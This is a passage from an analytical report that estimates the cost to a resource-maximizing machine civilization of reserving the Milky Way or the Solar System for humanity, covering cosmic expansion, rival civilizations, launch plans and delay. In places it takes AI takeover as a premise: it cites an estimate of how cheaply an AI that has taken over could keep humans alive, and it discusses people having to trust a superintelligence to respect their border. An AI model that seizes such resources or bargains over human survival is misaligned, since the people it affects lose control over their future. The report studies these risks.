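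Endurance may be a bigger obstacle than speed. The nearest separate group of galaxies, around the galaxy IC 342, is about 11 million light-years away. At a tenth of the speed of light the trip takes 110 million years, whereas the Voyager probes have lasted nearly fifty. On arrival, the machine has to brake and build a settlement from whatever it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a ship which can survive the crossing between stars can probably survive a longer one, since its cargo is inert on the way. To be confident that one probe gets through the dust, they would launch 40 at each galaxy for the longest flights at 99 per cent of light speed, and two at 80 per cent or less.

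Their reply seems right for the machine Bostrom has in mind. Even to settle the Milky Way, its probes would have to survive trips of up to 100,000 light-years or make many short ones, and the IC 342 group is only about a hundred times that distance away. A civilization with billions of stars could also tolerate losing nearly every probe it sent.

For people who want a human domain, smaller domains are insurance in case no ship can leave the galaxy. The Solar System would then be 4 × 10⁻¹² of the reachable stars, a smaller share than the one Bostrom mentions for the Milky Way, and three thousand stars would be about one part in 80 million (own calculations). So a hedonist confined to one galaxy could still offer humanity a few thousand stars by giving up about the same share of the reachable stars as Bostrom mentions for the whole Milky Way.

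### If dark energy is not constant

All of these counts assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps the same density forever. Its density stays constant only if w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is exactly −1. If w is higher, dark energy thins out as space grows and the expansion accelerates less.

Ord reported in 2021 that measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1. If w were −0.9, the limit would move out from 16.5 to 19.4 billion light-years, with 33 billion galaxies inside it. If w were −1.1, it would move in to 14.3 billion light-years, with 13 billion galaxies (own calculations). One galaxy would then be between 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 8 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, so errors of this size matter much less than the speed of the ships. A long-running disagreement about how fast the universe is expanding now also matters much less than ship speed. Davis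 reports that the rate measured from nearby objects is higher than the rate measured from the early universe by about five standard deviations. Using the higher rate would lower the number of galaxies by about a fifth (own calculation).

Larger departures of w from −1 would change the answer substantially. Heyl calculates that a rocket could reach galaxies out to a redshift (a measure of how much expansion has stretched their light) of 1.7 if w is −1 and 83 if w is −0.6, with no limit if w is −1/3 or higher. If w is below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. For a constant w of −1.1, this would happen in about 115 billion years (own calculation) and would destroy the preserve. Davis considers this unlikely because theories that allow it tend to be unstable.

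Since 2024 there has been some evidence that dark energy is weakening. Davis mentions early hints from exploding stars and from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. In March 2025 the DESI team published results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with other data, the results favoured changing dark energy over a constant by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars the team included. Physicists usually require five before claiming a discovery. Later in 2025 the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated the set that had given the strongest result, and the preference fell from 4.2 to 3.2 standard deviations.

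The DESI team summarized its data with a formula in which w changes steadily as space grows:

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ × (1 − a)

One of its fits has w₀ at about −0.75 and wₐ at about −0.86. If the formula continued to hold, w would rise past −1/3 when the universe reached 1.5 times its present size. The expansion would stop accelerating in about five billion years, dark energy would fade away, and there would be no horizon. Light leaving Earth now would pass a hundred billion galaxies in about 70 billion years, with no limit on how many it would eventually pass (own calculations, with matter at 32 per cent of today's energy density). In that case, Bostrom's figure would be an underestimate.

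This limit is unreliable because it depends on how dark energy will behave in the future, which no telescope can observe, and the formula only summarizes how dark energy has behaved in the past. Other theories fit the same data but predict a very different future. In a 2025 paper on the lifespan of the universe, Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted a model in which the expansion reverses and everything collapses about 20 billion years from now, which would destroy both hedonium and any human domain.

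An endless supply of galaxies might not be very useful either. Ord points out that most matter may have decayed by the time ships reached the farther ones, leaving only stray particles that would take more energy to collect than they could provide. Ships would also eventually run into other civilizations.

Basing the share on the nearer galaxies is safer, because the models give similar results for them. In the next 14 billion years, light leaving Earth now will reach galaxies that are currently 9.4 billion light-years away if dark energy is constant, or 9.9 billion if it weakens as in the DESI fit. Either way, the light will pass about four billion galaxies (own calculation), so one galaxy is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total.

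## How other civilizations would change the share

The counts of reachable galaxies don't account for other civilizations. If others are also expanding, ships from Earth will find some of those galaxies occupied. The Milky Way would then be a larger share of what is left to divide between people and machines.

### Civilizations that spread fast and visibly

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate how much territory one expanding civilization would end up with. They call a civilization "grabby" if it spreads in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and keeps that space unless a rival takes it. In their model, grabby civilizations appear at random places outside one another's territory and all spread equally fast. To count galaxies, Hanson and colleagues assume two civilizations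 stop where their frontiers meet.

One of the model's three parameters is a power, n, that sets how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time. Evolution may have had to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T grows as Tⁿ, and on the rare planets that succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years, so n steps should leave gaps of about 5.4 ÷ (n + 1) billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies 12.5 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which implies 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value for n and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

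Another parameter sets how early civilizations appear. The model treats today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. Hanson and colleagues think this date is informative even if humanity never becomes grabby. They compare it to standing on a strange planet and sensing that you could jump 1.3 metres, from which you could learn about the planet's gravity without jumping.

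The last parameter is expansion speed. By the time a typical grabby civilization begins, others already fill a third to a half of the universe. If they spread slowly, their territories would appear as patches in the sky, usually much larger than the full Moon, but astronomers see none. Fast expansion explains this, because a fast frontier arrives soon after its light, so few observers have time to see it before it reaches them. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light.

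With these inputs, each civilization gets between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies. A sphere holding that many would have a radius of 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years (own calculation). If people or their machines expanded, they would meet neighbours in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

One galaxy is between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ of such a territory, which is 700 to 200,000 times its share of everything light could reach (own calculation). The Milky Way's share of the stars is larger, because most of the galaxies counted are small. Hanson and colleagues put the average galaxy at 10⁸ stars and the Milky Way at 10¹¹, which would make the Milky Way's share between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻².

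Their average is almost certainly too low. Combined with their density of galaxies, it implies fewer than 10²⁰ stars in the observable universe, while Armstrong and Sandberg estimate 5 × 10²². If the affectable universe has 10²¹ stars, as assumed earlier, the Milky Way equals about ten average galaxies, and its share of the stars is between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ (own calculations). For a hedonist, losing that share is like losing between 10 seconds and 53 minutes of a year's pleasure.

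### What the silence implies

Nobody seems to have reached the Milky Way, which limits how common civilizations that spread between galaxies can be. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their travel calculations backwards to count the galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. They found 263,000 for probes launched a billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million for probes launched five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed. Such early launches are plausible, since by one estimate three-quarters of the stars in the Milky Way that could host complex life are older than the Sun.

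If each of those 388 million galaxies had a 1 in 130 million chance of sending probes in time, about three sets of probes should have arrived, and the chance of none arriving would be only 5 per cent. The lack of any sign of probes therefore suggests that expanding civilizations are at least about that rare. Even at that rarity, there could be about 30 of them among the 4.13 billion galaxies that probes from Earth could reach at 99 per cent of light speed (own calculations).

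How common they probably are depends on what people should conclude from their own existence. The self-indication assumption (SIA) tells them to reason as if someone had picked them at random from all possible observers. Worlds with more observers in their position then become more probable. Lukas Finnveden applies this in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). Let f be the chance that an Earth-like planet produces a civilization that spreads between galaxies, and let N be the number of planets from which one could have reached the Milky Way by now, which he puts at 1.74 × 10¹⁶. The chance that none did is

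(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

If every order of magnitude of f is equally likely beforehand, the prior density is proportional to 1/f. SIA multiplies it by f, because the number of observers like us is proportional to f. The two factors cancel, leaving e^(−fN), the probability that no civilization has reached the Milky Way. The median of f is then ln 2 ÷ N, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ (own calculation). Finnveden's simulation, with a more complicated prior, gives 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. At the median, an average of about 0.7 civilizations would have reached the Milky Way by now, so SIA makes civilizations nearly as common as they could be given that we see none.

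Finnveden then simulated expansion at 80 per cent of light speed. At the median f, ships from Earth arrive first at only 0.5 per cent of the space they could reach. The average over all values of f is 5 per cent, because a minority of scenarios have few rivals. A hedonist can't avoid this conclusion just by rejecting SIA. Finnveden prefers a decision theory in which a person's choice counts once for each person who reasons the same way from the same evidence. For a total utilitarian, crowded worlds then matter more in proportion to the number of such people, which leads to the same choices as SIA.

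SIA also makes slow ships more probable, because slow expansion leaves more empty space in which people like us can appear. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, show that applying SIA means dividing the prior probability of each maximum speed v by v³. Someone who thought maximum speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of light speed equally likely should become 99.9 per cent sure of the lower one. At that speed, ships from Earth could reach only about 20 million galaxies, even if there were no rival civilizations.

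A search of the sky that finds nothing weakens this effect. If the search would have detected a fraction F of the expanding civilizations whose light has reached Earth, the divisor becomes v³ + F(1 − v³). In the same example, a search with F = 0.5 lowers confidence in slow ships from 99.9 to 63 per cent (own calculation), and a perfect search (F = 1) restores the original 50 per cent. Olson and Ord don't estimate F for existing astronomy, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains today.

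SIA also lowers the estimated chance that a civilization like ours ever expands, and no search can reverse that. This doesn't change the Milky Way's share, but it makes it less likely that anyone from Earth will have other galaxies to divide.

### Weak points in the models

The argument that humans are early is the most disputed part of Hanson and colleagues' case. Small, dim stars last far longer than the Sun. If their planets can host civilizations, most civilizations should appear long after today, and humanity is strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. Once grabby civilizations have filled the universe, no empty space is left where new ones could appear.

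Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds that it may be better to explain humanity's timing without a deadline. Planets around long-lived stars are probably uninhabitable, in which case humanity isn't very early. The paper uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Hanson and colleagues rely on the same assumption implicitly. The Center estimates about an 85 per cent chance that no grabby civilization lies in the region light from Earth can still reach. For someone certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, rivals become likely again. With SIA, the Center is almost certain that there are many rivals, as Finnveden's result would suggest.

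The models also rest on very little data. Estimates of the number of hard steps differ by a factor of three depending on which of two gaps in Earth's history is used. The rate at which civilizations appear is estimated from a single date. Hanson and colleagues say that their formula for that rate fits worst if humanity is among the first civilizations, which is also the case in which each civilization gets the most galaxies. Their upper figure is therefore less reliable than their lower one.

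They also assume that people would notice an expanding civilization. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the evidence counts only against loud civilizations that use the energy of whole galaxies, not against machines that spread quietly. Armstrong and Sandberg think that colonizing the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. A quiet civilization might expand just to stop others from doing so. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) argues that any civilization able to cross between galaxies would have this motive.

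If expansion is hard to see, we cannot infer its speed from seeing no other civilizations. The size of each territory in the model grows with the cube of that speed. If Hanson and colleagues' lower figure of 10⁵ galaxies describes expansion at half the speed of light, each civilization would get only 800 galaxies at a tenth of light speed, and the Milky Way would hold a little over 1 per cent of the stars in those galaxies (own calculation).

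### How large the share could become

The table compares the estimates. The shares are this report's own calculations. Finnveden's rows assume that 10 billion galaxies can be reached at 80 per cent of light speed. The Center's rows come from two scenarios it describes as illustrations, in which a civilization from Earth gets 0.1 per cent and 31 per cent of the region light can reach. Hanson and colleagues count smaller galaxies than the others do, so the column for stars is the better comparison.

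| Estimate | Galaxies for Earth's civilization | Milky Way's share of galaxies | Milky Way's share of stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals, at light speed | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, few rivals | 6 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Finnveden, average | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Finnveden, median f | 5 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, many rivals | 2 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
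| Hanson and colleagues, high | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hanson and colleagues, low | 10⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |

Rivals could raise the Milky Way's share of the stars by a factor of 400,000, but only to one part in 10,000. Slow, invisible rivals might raise it to about 1 per cent. For the share to reach a tenth, Earth's civilization would have to meet its neighbours about 22 million light-years away in every direction (own calculation). In one of Hanson and colleagues' two worked scenarios, with expansion at half the speed of light, there is a 1 per cent chance of meeting the nearest neighbour within 19 million years. Earth's frontier would have travelled about 10 million light-years by then, but it would probably have much more room in other directions.

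The share of value also depends on what rival civilizations would do with the galaxies. Finnveden estimates that, without Earth's expansion, they would eventually have taken 64 per cent of the space Earth gets. If they would have used it as well as the hedonium machines would, Earth's expansion adds only 36 per cent of the value it would add without rivals. Giving up the Milky Way would then lose a fraction of that gain 2.8 times as large as it would without rivals (own calculation). If the rivals would have filled their galaxies with suffering, expansion would add more value than it would without rivals, and the fraction lost would be smaller.

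Rivals also give the people in the preserve a reason to want the machines to expand. Outsiders will be able to reach the Local Group for about another 100 billion years, and Hanson and colleagues expect neighbours within two billion. If nobody from Earth had settled the surrounding galaxies, rivals could arrive at the Milky Way while most of its stars were still shining. Machines that held those galaxies could stop them, but only if their goal included protecting the preserve as well as leaving it alone.

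Two explanations of the silence would make the share large. One is that a civilization is already here and prevents others from expanding, a possibility that Armstrong and Sandberg say their results do little to weaken. It might allow people no more than the Solar System. The other is that nobody can travel between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that if large grains of intergalactic dust were ten times as common as they assume, probes would have trouble getting beyond the Local Group. The Milky Way would then hold between a fifth and a half of the stars within reach. They doubt that any limit on technology would stop every species, but the silence is some evidence for such a limit. A hedonist who sees no rivals should therefore be a little less confident that other galaxies are available.

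## What protecting the domain costs in delay

The Milky Way's share, s, measures only the matter that people would keep. The fraction forgone, 1 − (1 − s)(1 − d), also depends on the delay loss, d. Because the first probes have to start from inside the domain, the rules that protect it can delay the machines outside it. The hedonist would lose about 3,200 galaxies under a treaty that saved a single planet but kept every probe at home for a thousand years (own calculation).

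### What a year of delay loses

A light signal that leaves Earth now can travel 16.5 billion light-years on the comoving map, and one that leaves next year can travel about one light-year less. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a small cut in the radius removes three times as large a fraction of the volume:

3 × 1 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. Multiplying one in 5.5 billion by his unrounded count of 17.5 billion galaxies gives a loss of 3.2 galaxies a year, the figure used in the calculations below. This is an average, because galaxies that gravity holds together pass out of reach as a group. The loss is about 5,800 stars a second (own calculation).

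Ord gives the loss for longer delays:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

In the last row, only the Local Group is still reachable. The billion-year figure is rounded generously, since a direct calculation gives 17 per cent. Half the galaxies would be out of reach after 3.8 billion years, while the Sun was still shining (own calculations). The percentages barely depend on ship speed, provided it is at least 2 per cent of light speed. Slower ships can reach a smaller sphere, but waiting shrinks it by nearly the same proportion.

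Stars also burn fuel during a delay. The Sun turns about one part in 15 trillion of its mass into light each year, which is 2,700 times smaller than the yearly loss to expansion (own calculation). Ord thinks the wasted starlight would be insignificant if a civilization could harness any reasonable fraction of the mass of ordinary matter.

If machines could use only starlight, the waste would matter more. Ord says stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. At their present brightness, the Milky Way's stars would take at most 18 billion years to radiate that much, so each year of waiting would waste at least one part in 18 billion of that light. That would add about a third to the loss from expansion. The addition might be larger, because the distance to other galaxies keeps growing and a ship that leaves a year late arrives more than a year late. At a galaxy that light would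 reach 27 billion years from now, it would arrive about five years late (own calculations).

Paul Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, reached a similar figure from the age of the universe alone. He argues that if the universe is at least 10 billion years old, the value within reach can't be falling by more than about one part in 10 billion a year, because a much faster process would already have left almost nothing. An Effective Altruism Forum entry revised by Pablo (2023) credits the bound to Christiano and applies it to the combined effect of the universe expanding and burning down.

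Christiano's bound holds only as an order of magnitude. The measured loss from expansion is already nearly twice as large. The volume that light from here could reach has also shrunk to about 2 per cent of what it was at the Big Bang, an average loss of one part in 3.4 billion a year (own calculation). A process that destroyed one part in a billion every year would still have left 1/22,000 of the original after 10 billion years, so the fact that something remains does not rule it out. A process a thousand times faster than the bound would have left nothing, so the argument is still useful for limiting losses from causes that nobody has thought of, as long as those causes have been at work all along.

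### The domain and the delay in one unit

A year of delay loses 3.2 galaxies, so giving up one average galaxy loses as much as a delay of about four months. The Milky Way has more stars than an average galaxy, and giving up its share of the stars, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, is equivalent to a delay of about 16 months. On the same measure, 3,000 stars are equivalent to half a second of delay and the Solar System to about a sixth of a millisecond (own calculations).

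This exchange rate matters most for the smallest domains. Sparing Earth might be a large sacrifice because it holds about half of the rock and metal in the inner planets (Section 2). Building factories there as fast as possible would also heat the planet until nobody could live on it, so sparing people means building more slowly or elsewhere. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping physical humans alive would probably slow an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control.

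The estimate of resources fits the expansion figures, since a month's delay loses 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of what is within reach and a year's delay loses 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The estimate of the slowdown is a judgement about factories nobody has designed. Even if that estimate is right, a month's delay loses about 15 billion times as much as the Solar System's share of the stars (own calculations). Anyone negotiating for Earth should therefore care much more about how quickly the machines can start elsewhere than about how much of the Solar System they leave alone.

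### Getting the machines started

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how expansion could begin in the Solar System. Machines build a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet. Electromagnetic launchers throw the material into space, where a factory turns it into thin mirrors that orbit the Sun and focus its light onto engines or solar cells. The new collectors beam power back to the mine, speeding up the digging.

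The paper assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, half of the material is suitable, and turning it into working collectors takes five years. Under these assumptions, each square kilometre of collectors lifts enough material in five years to build about 670 more square kilometres (own calculation). Mercury is fully dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the digging happens in the last four years. A starting array a thousand times smaller would add only about five years, because one extra round of growth makes up the difference (own calculation).

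Fixed launchers, such as lasers or coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnetic fields, then fire the probes directly at their target galaxies. At half the speed of light, the plan uses 231 million probes of 35 tonnes each, two per galaxy. If a third of the sunlight is captured and the launchers lose half of that, launching them would take half an hour of the Sun's output. The 1.5 billion fusion-braked probes that travel at 80 per cent of light speed would take six hours, the longest of the cases. The antimatter probes weigh only 5 kilograms each, so even 165 billion would take a little over two hours.

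The launch is so short because Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid and build an industry from it. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs a gram and contains everything needed to grow an oak that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil that other living things have prepared, and an asteroid has no air or liquid water. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980, which would need 500 years to copy itself. Launching machines of that size to every reachable galaxy would take between 938 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output. If no probe left until the whole fleet was ready, the longest case would put about two in every million reachable galaxies out of reach (own calculation).

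Armstrong and Sandberg's other strong assumption is that machines can do every task without people, including building more machines. Without that, the number of collectors could not grow 670-fold in five years. They say that the details hardly matter once growth feeds on itself, and for the hedonist's purposes they are right. If processing took ten years instead of five, the swarm would take more than 50 years to build and about 75 more galaxies would move out of reach. If the whole project took a hundred times as long as planned, the loss would still be only about 6 × 10⁻⁷ of the total (own calculations).

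Armstrong and Sandberg regard dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their plan. Dust could affect the domain directly, because there is much more of it inside a galaxy than between galaxies. They concede that launching the whole fleet from the Sun may be unfeasible, and suggest a few staging points several thousand light-years outside the Milky Way. If every probe lost 10,000 years on the detour, the fleet would reach 32,000 fewer galaxies (own calculation). With staging points in several directions, most probes would pass one on the way and lose much less time.

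The people in the domain would lose little under the plan: Mercury, which has about 1/8,000 of the mass of all the planets, and a few hours of sunlight, almost all of which misses Earth. Collectors could turn edge-on whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun, so they don't shade it. People might still object, for reasons other than resources, to taking a planet apart or to letting machines control so much power so close to home.

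### What different borders cost

If the treaty reserves the whole Milky Way for humanity but lets the machines use Mercury and a few hours of sunlight before they leave, the domain adds no delay, apart from any detour around the dust. The hedonist still loses about 100 galaxies to the 31 years of construction, but would lose them without a domain too. Because of the domain, the hedonist gives up only the share reserved for humanity, as Bostrom assumed.

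If the domain is only the Solar System, but the treaty forbids the machines to build anything inside it, someone still has to send out one probe, or there would be no expansion at all. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away and has at least one planet that machines could take apart. The star gives off less than 0.2 per cent of the Sun's light, so a launch that takes six hours at the Sun would take about five months there. If the probe travels at nearly the speed of light, the total delay is roughly five years, which puts about 15 galaxies out of reach (own calculations).

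A five-year delay loses 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable galaxies, and the Milky Way's 250 billion stars are 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable stars. Protecting a single star with a rule that causes this delay therefore gives up more than reserving the whole Milky Way without the rule.

The five-year figure also depends on how the first probe gets up to speed without a Dyson swarm. Accelerating one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probes to half the speed of light takes 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules, about as much energy as humanity now uses in nine months, even if the launcher wastes none. The probe would arrive after eight and a half years. A probe as slow as Voyager 1 would take 75,000 years, by which time 240,000 galaxies would have moved out of reach of even a fleet capable of light speed (own calculations). People who want the Solar System left alone and also want the hedonist's agreement should offer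 to pay for a fast first probe.

A treaty that forbids the machines to build anywhere in the Milky Way would put much more out of their reach. They would have to begin in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Even at the speed of light, the trip would take so long that they would lose 8 million galaxies, or about 0.05 per cent of everything within reach. By the hedonist's standard, this is like losing four hours of a year's pleasure, while losing the Milky Way's own stars is like losing eight milliseconds (own calculations).

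Slower ships lose a larger fraction of their reachable galaxies under this rule. A wait of a given length causes the same fractional loss at any speed, but a detour takes longer in a slower ship. At half the speed of light, the trip to Andromeda takes 5 million years, and the delay puts 0.09 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach. That is twice the fraction lost near light speed, but only about 2 million galaxies, because the slower ships could reach an eighth as many to begin with (own calculation).

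The delay also depends heavily on where the border runs. The Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy that orbits the Milky Way, is about 160,000 light-years away and has billions of stars. If the treaty protects the Milky Way but not its satellites, the machines can start there. If it protects the whole Local Group, which gravity and expansion would make easier to defend, they have to go to the IC 342 group, about 11 million light-years away. The table assumes travel at light speed and includes only the extra delay that each rule causes (own calculations).

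| Where the machines may not build | Where they start | Extra delay | Galaxies lost | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere until the launch is over | Solar System | None | None | 0 |
| Solar System | Proxima Centauri | 5 years | 15 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Milky Way without its satellites | Large Magellanic Cloud | 160,000 years | 500,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Milky Way and its satellites | Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 8 million | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
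| Local Group | IC 342 group | 11 million years | 35 million | 2 × 10⁻³ |

Extending the border from the Milky Way and its satellites to the Local Group adds fewer than 55 galaxies to the domain but means losing 27 million others. Letting the machines use the domain briefly and then leave would avoid nearly all of that loss. The people inside would have to trust the machines to leave, but in Bostrom's scenario they already have to trust a superintelligence to respect the border.

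### Waiting on purpose

People might also want the machines to wait, because turning galaxies into hedonium is hard to undo and could be a terrible mistake if hedonistic utilitarianism is false. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, recommends a "long reflection", in which humanity, once it has made itself safe from catastrophe, works out what it should do with its future. He warns against treating the receding galaxies as grounds for "a grand strategy of haste".

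A century of reflection would put 320 galaxies out of reach, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ of the total, and a million years would put 3.2 million out of reach. The century would forfeit about 70 times as many stars as reserving the Milky Way, and the million years about 700,000 times as many. By the reasoning about relative scale in section 4, the century is worthwhile if it improves the expected result by one part in 55 million, and the million years if they improve it by one part in 5,500. Ships 0.006 per cent faster would also make up for the million-year delay (own calculations).

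A century spent studying what has value would very probably meet these low thresholds. But the main danger of waiting is a disaster that ends the project, rather than the loss of receding galaxies. If each century brings a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a disaster, the expected loss over one century is more than 500 times the loss from receding galaxies. Over a million years, the chance of losing everything rises to nearly 10 per cent, compared with a certain loss of 0.02 per cent from receding galaxies (own calculations). A hedonist asked to accept a long wait should worry less about the receding galaxies than about who would be in charge during the wait and whether they could keep the peace.

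The machines could avoid most of the loss by sending the probes first and the instructions later. A radio message sent a million years after a probe that travels at 99 per cent of the speed of light would overtake it after about 100 million years. More than 99.9999 per cent of the galaxies within reach are beyond that point, so the message would arrive first and the probe would lose no time. At the nearer galaxies, probes would have to wait up to about a million years for instructions (own calculations). Armstrong and Sandberg similarly suggest that a civilization might fill the universe with "police probes", which would sit unobtrusively in each galaxy and do nothing except prevent others from using it.

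Under this plan, a probe that obeys a message sent a million years later might also obey a forged one. Whoever controlled the transmitter when the reflection ended would control billions of galaxies, so every faction would have a reason to seize it before then. People might also conclude, after reflecting, that nobody should have claimed the galaxies. The probes could be built to switch off if no valid message came, but then a disaster on Earth that prevented the message would end the expansion.

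Rival civilizations increase the loss from delay. If two frontiers approach each other at the same speed, each year that one side waits moves the meeting point half a year's travel closer to its home. Hanson and colleagues' territories are between 230 million and 1.5 billion light-years in radius. With expansion at nearly the speed of light, a year's wait would lose between one part in 150 million and one part in a billion of such a territory, which is between 5 and 36 times the fraction lost without rivals. Travelling to Andromeda before expanding would lose between 0.25 and 1.6 per cent of everything Earth's civilization could ever hold, and reflecting for a million years would lose between 0.1 and 0.65 per cent. Even in the smallest of these territories, where the Milky Way's share of the stars is as high as one part in 10,000, starting from Andromeda would lose about 160 times as much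 as giving up the Milky Way (own calculations).
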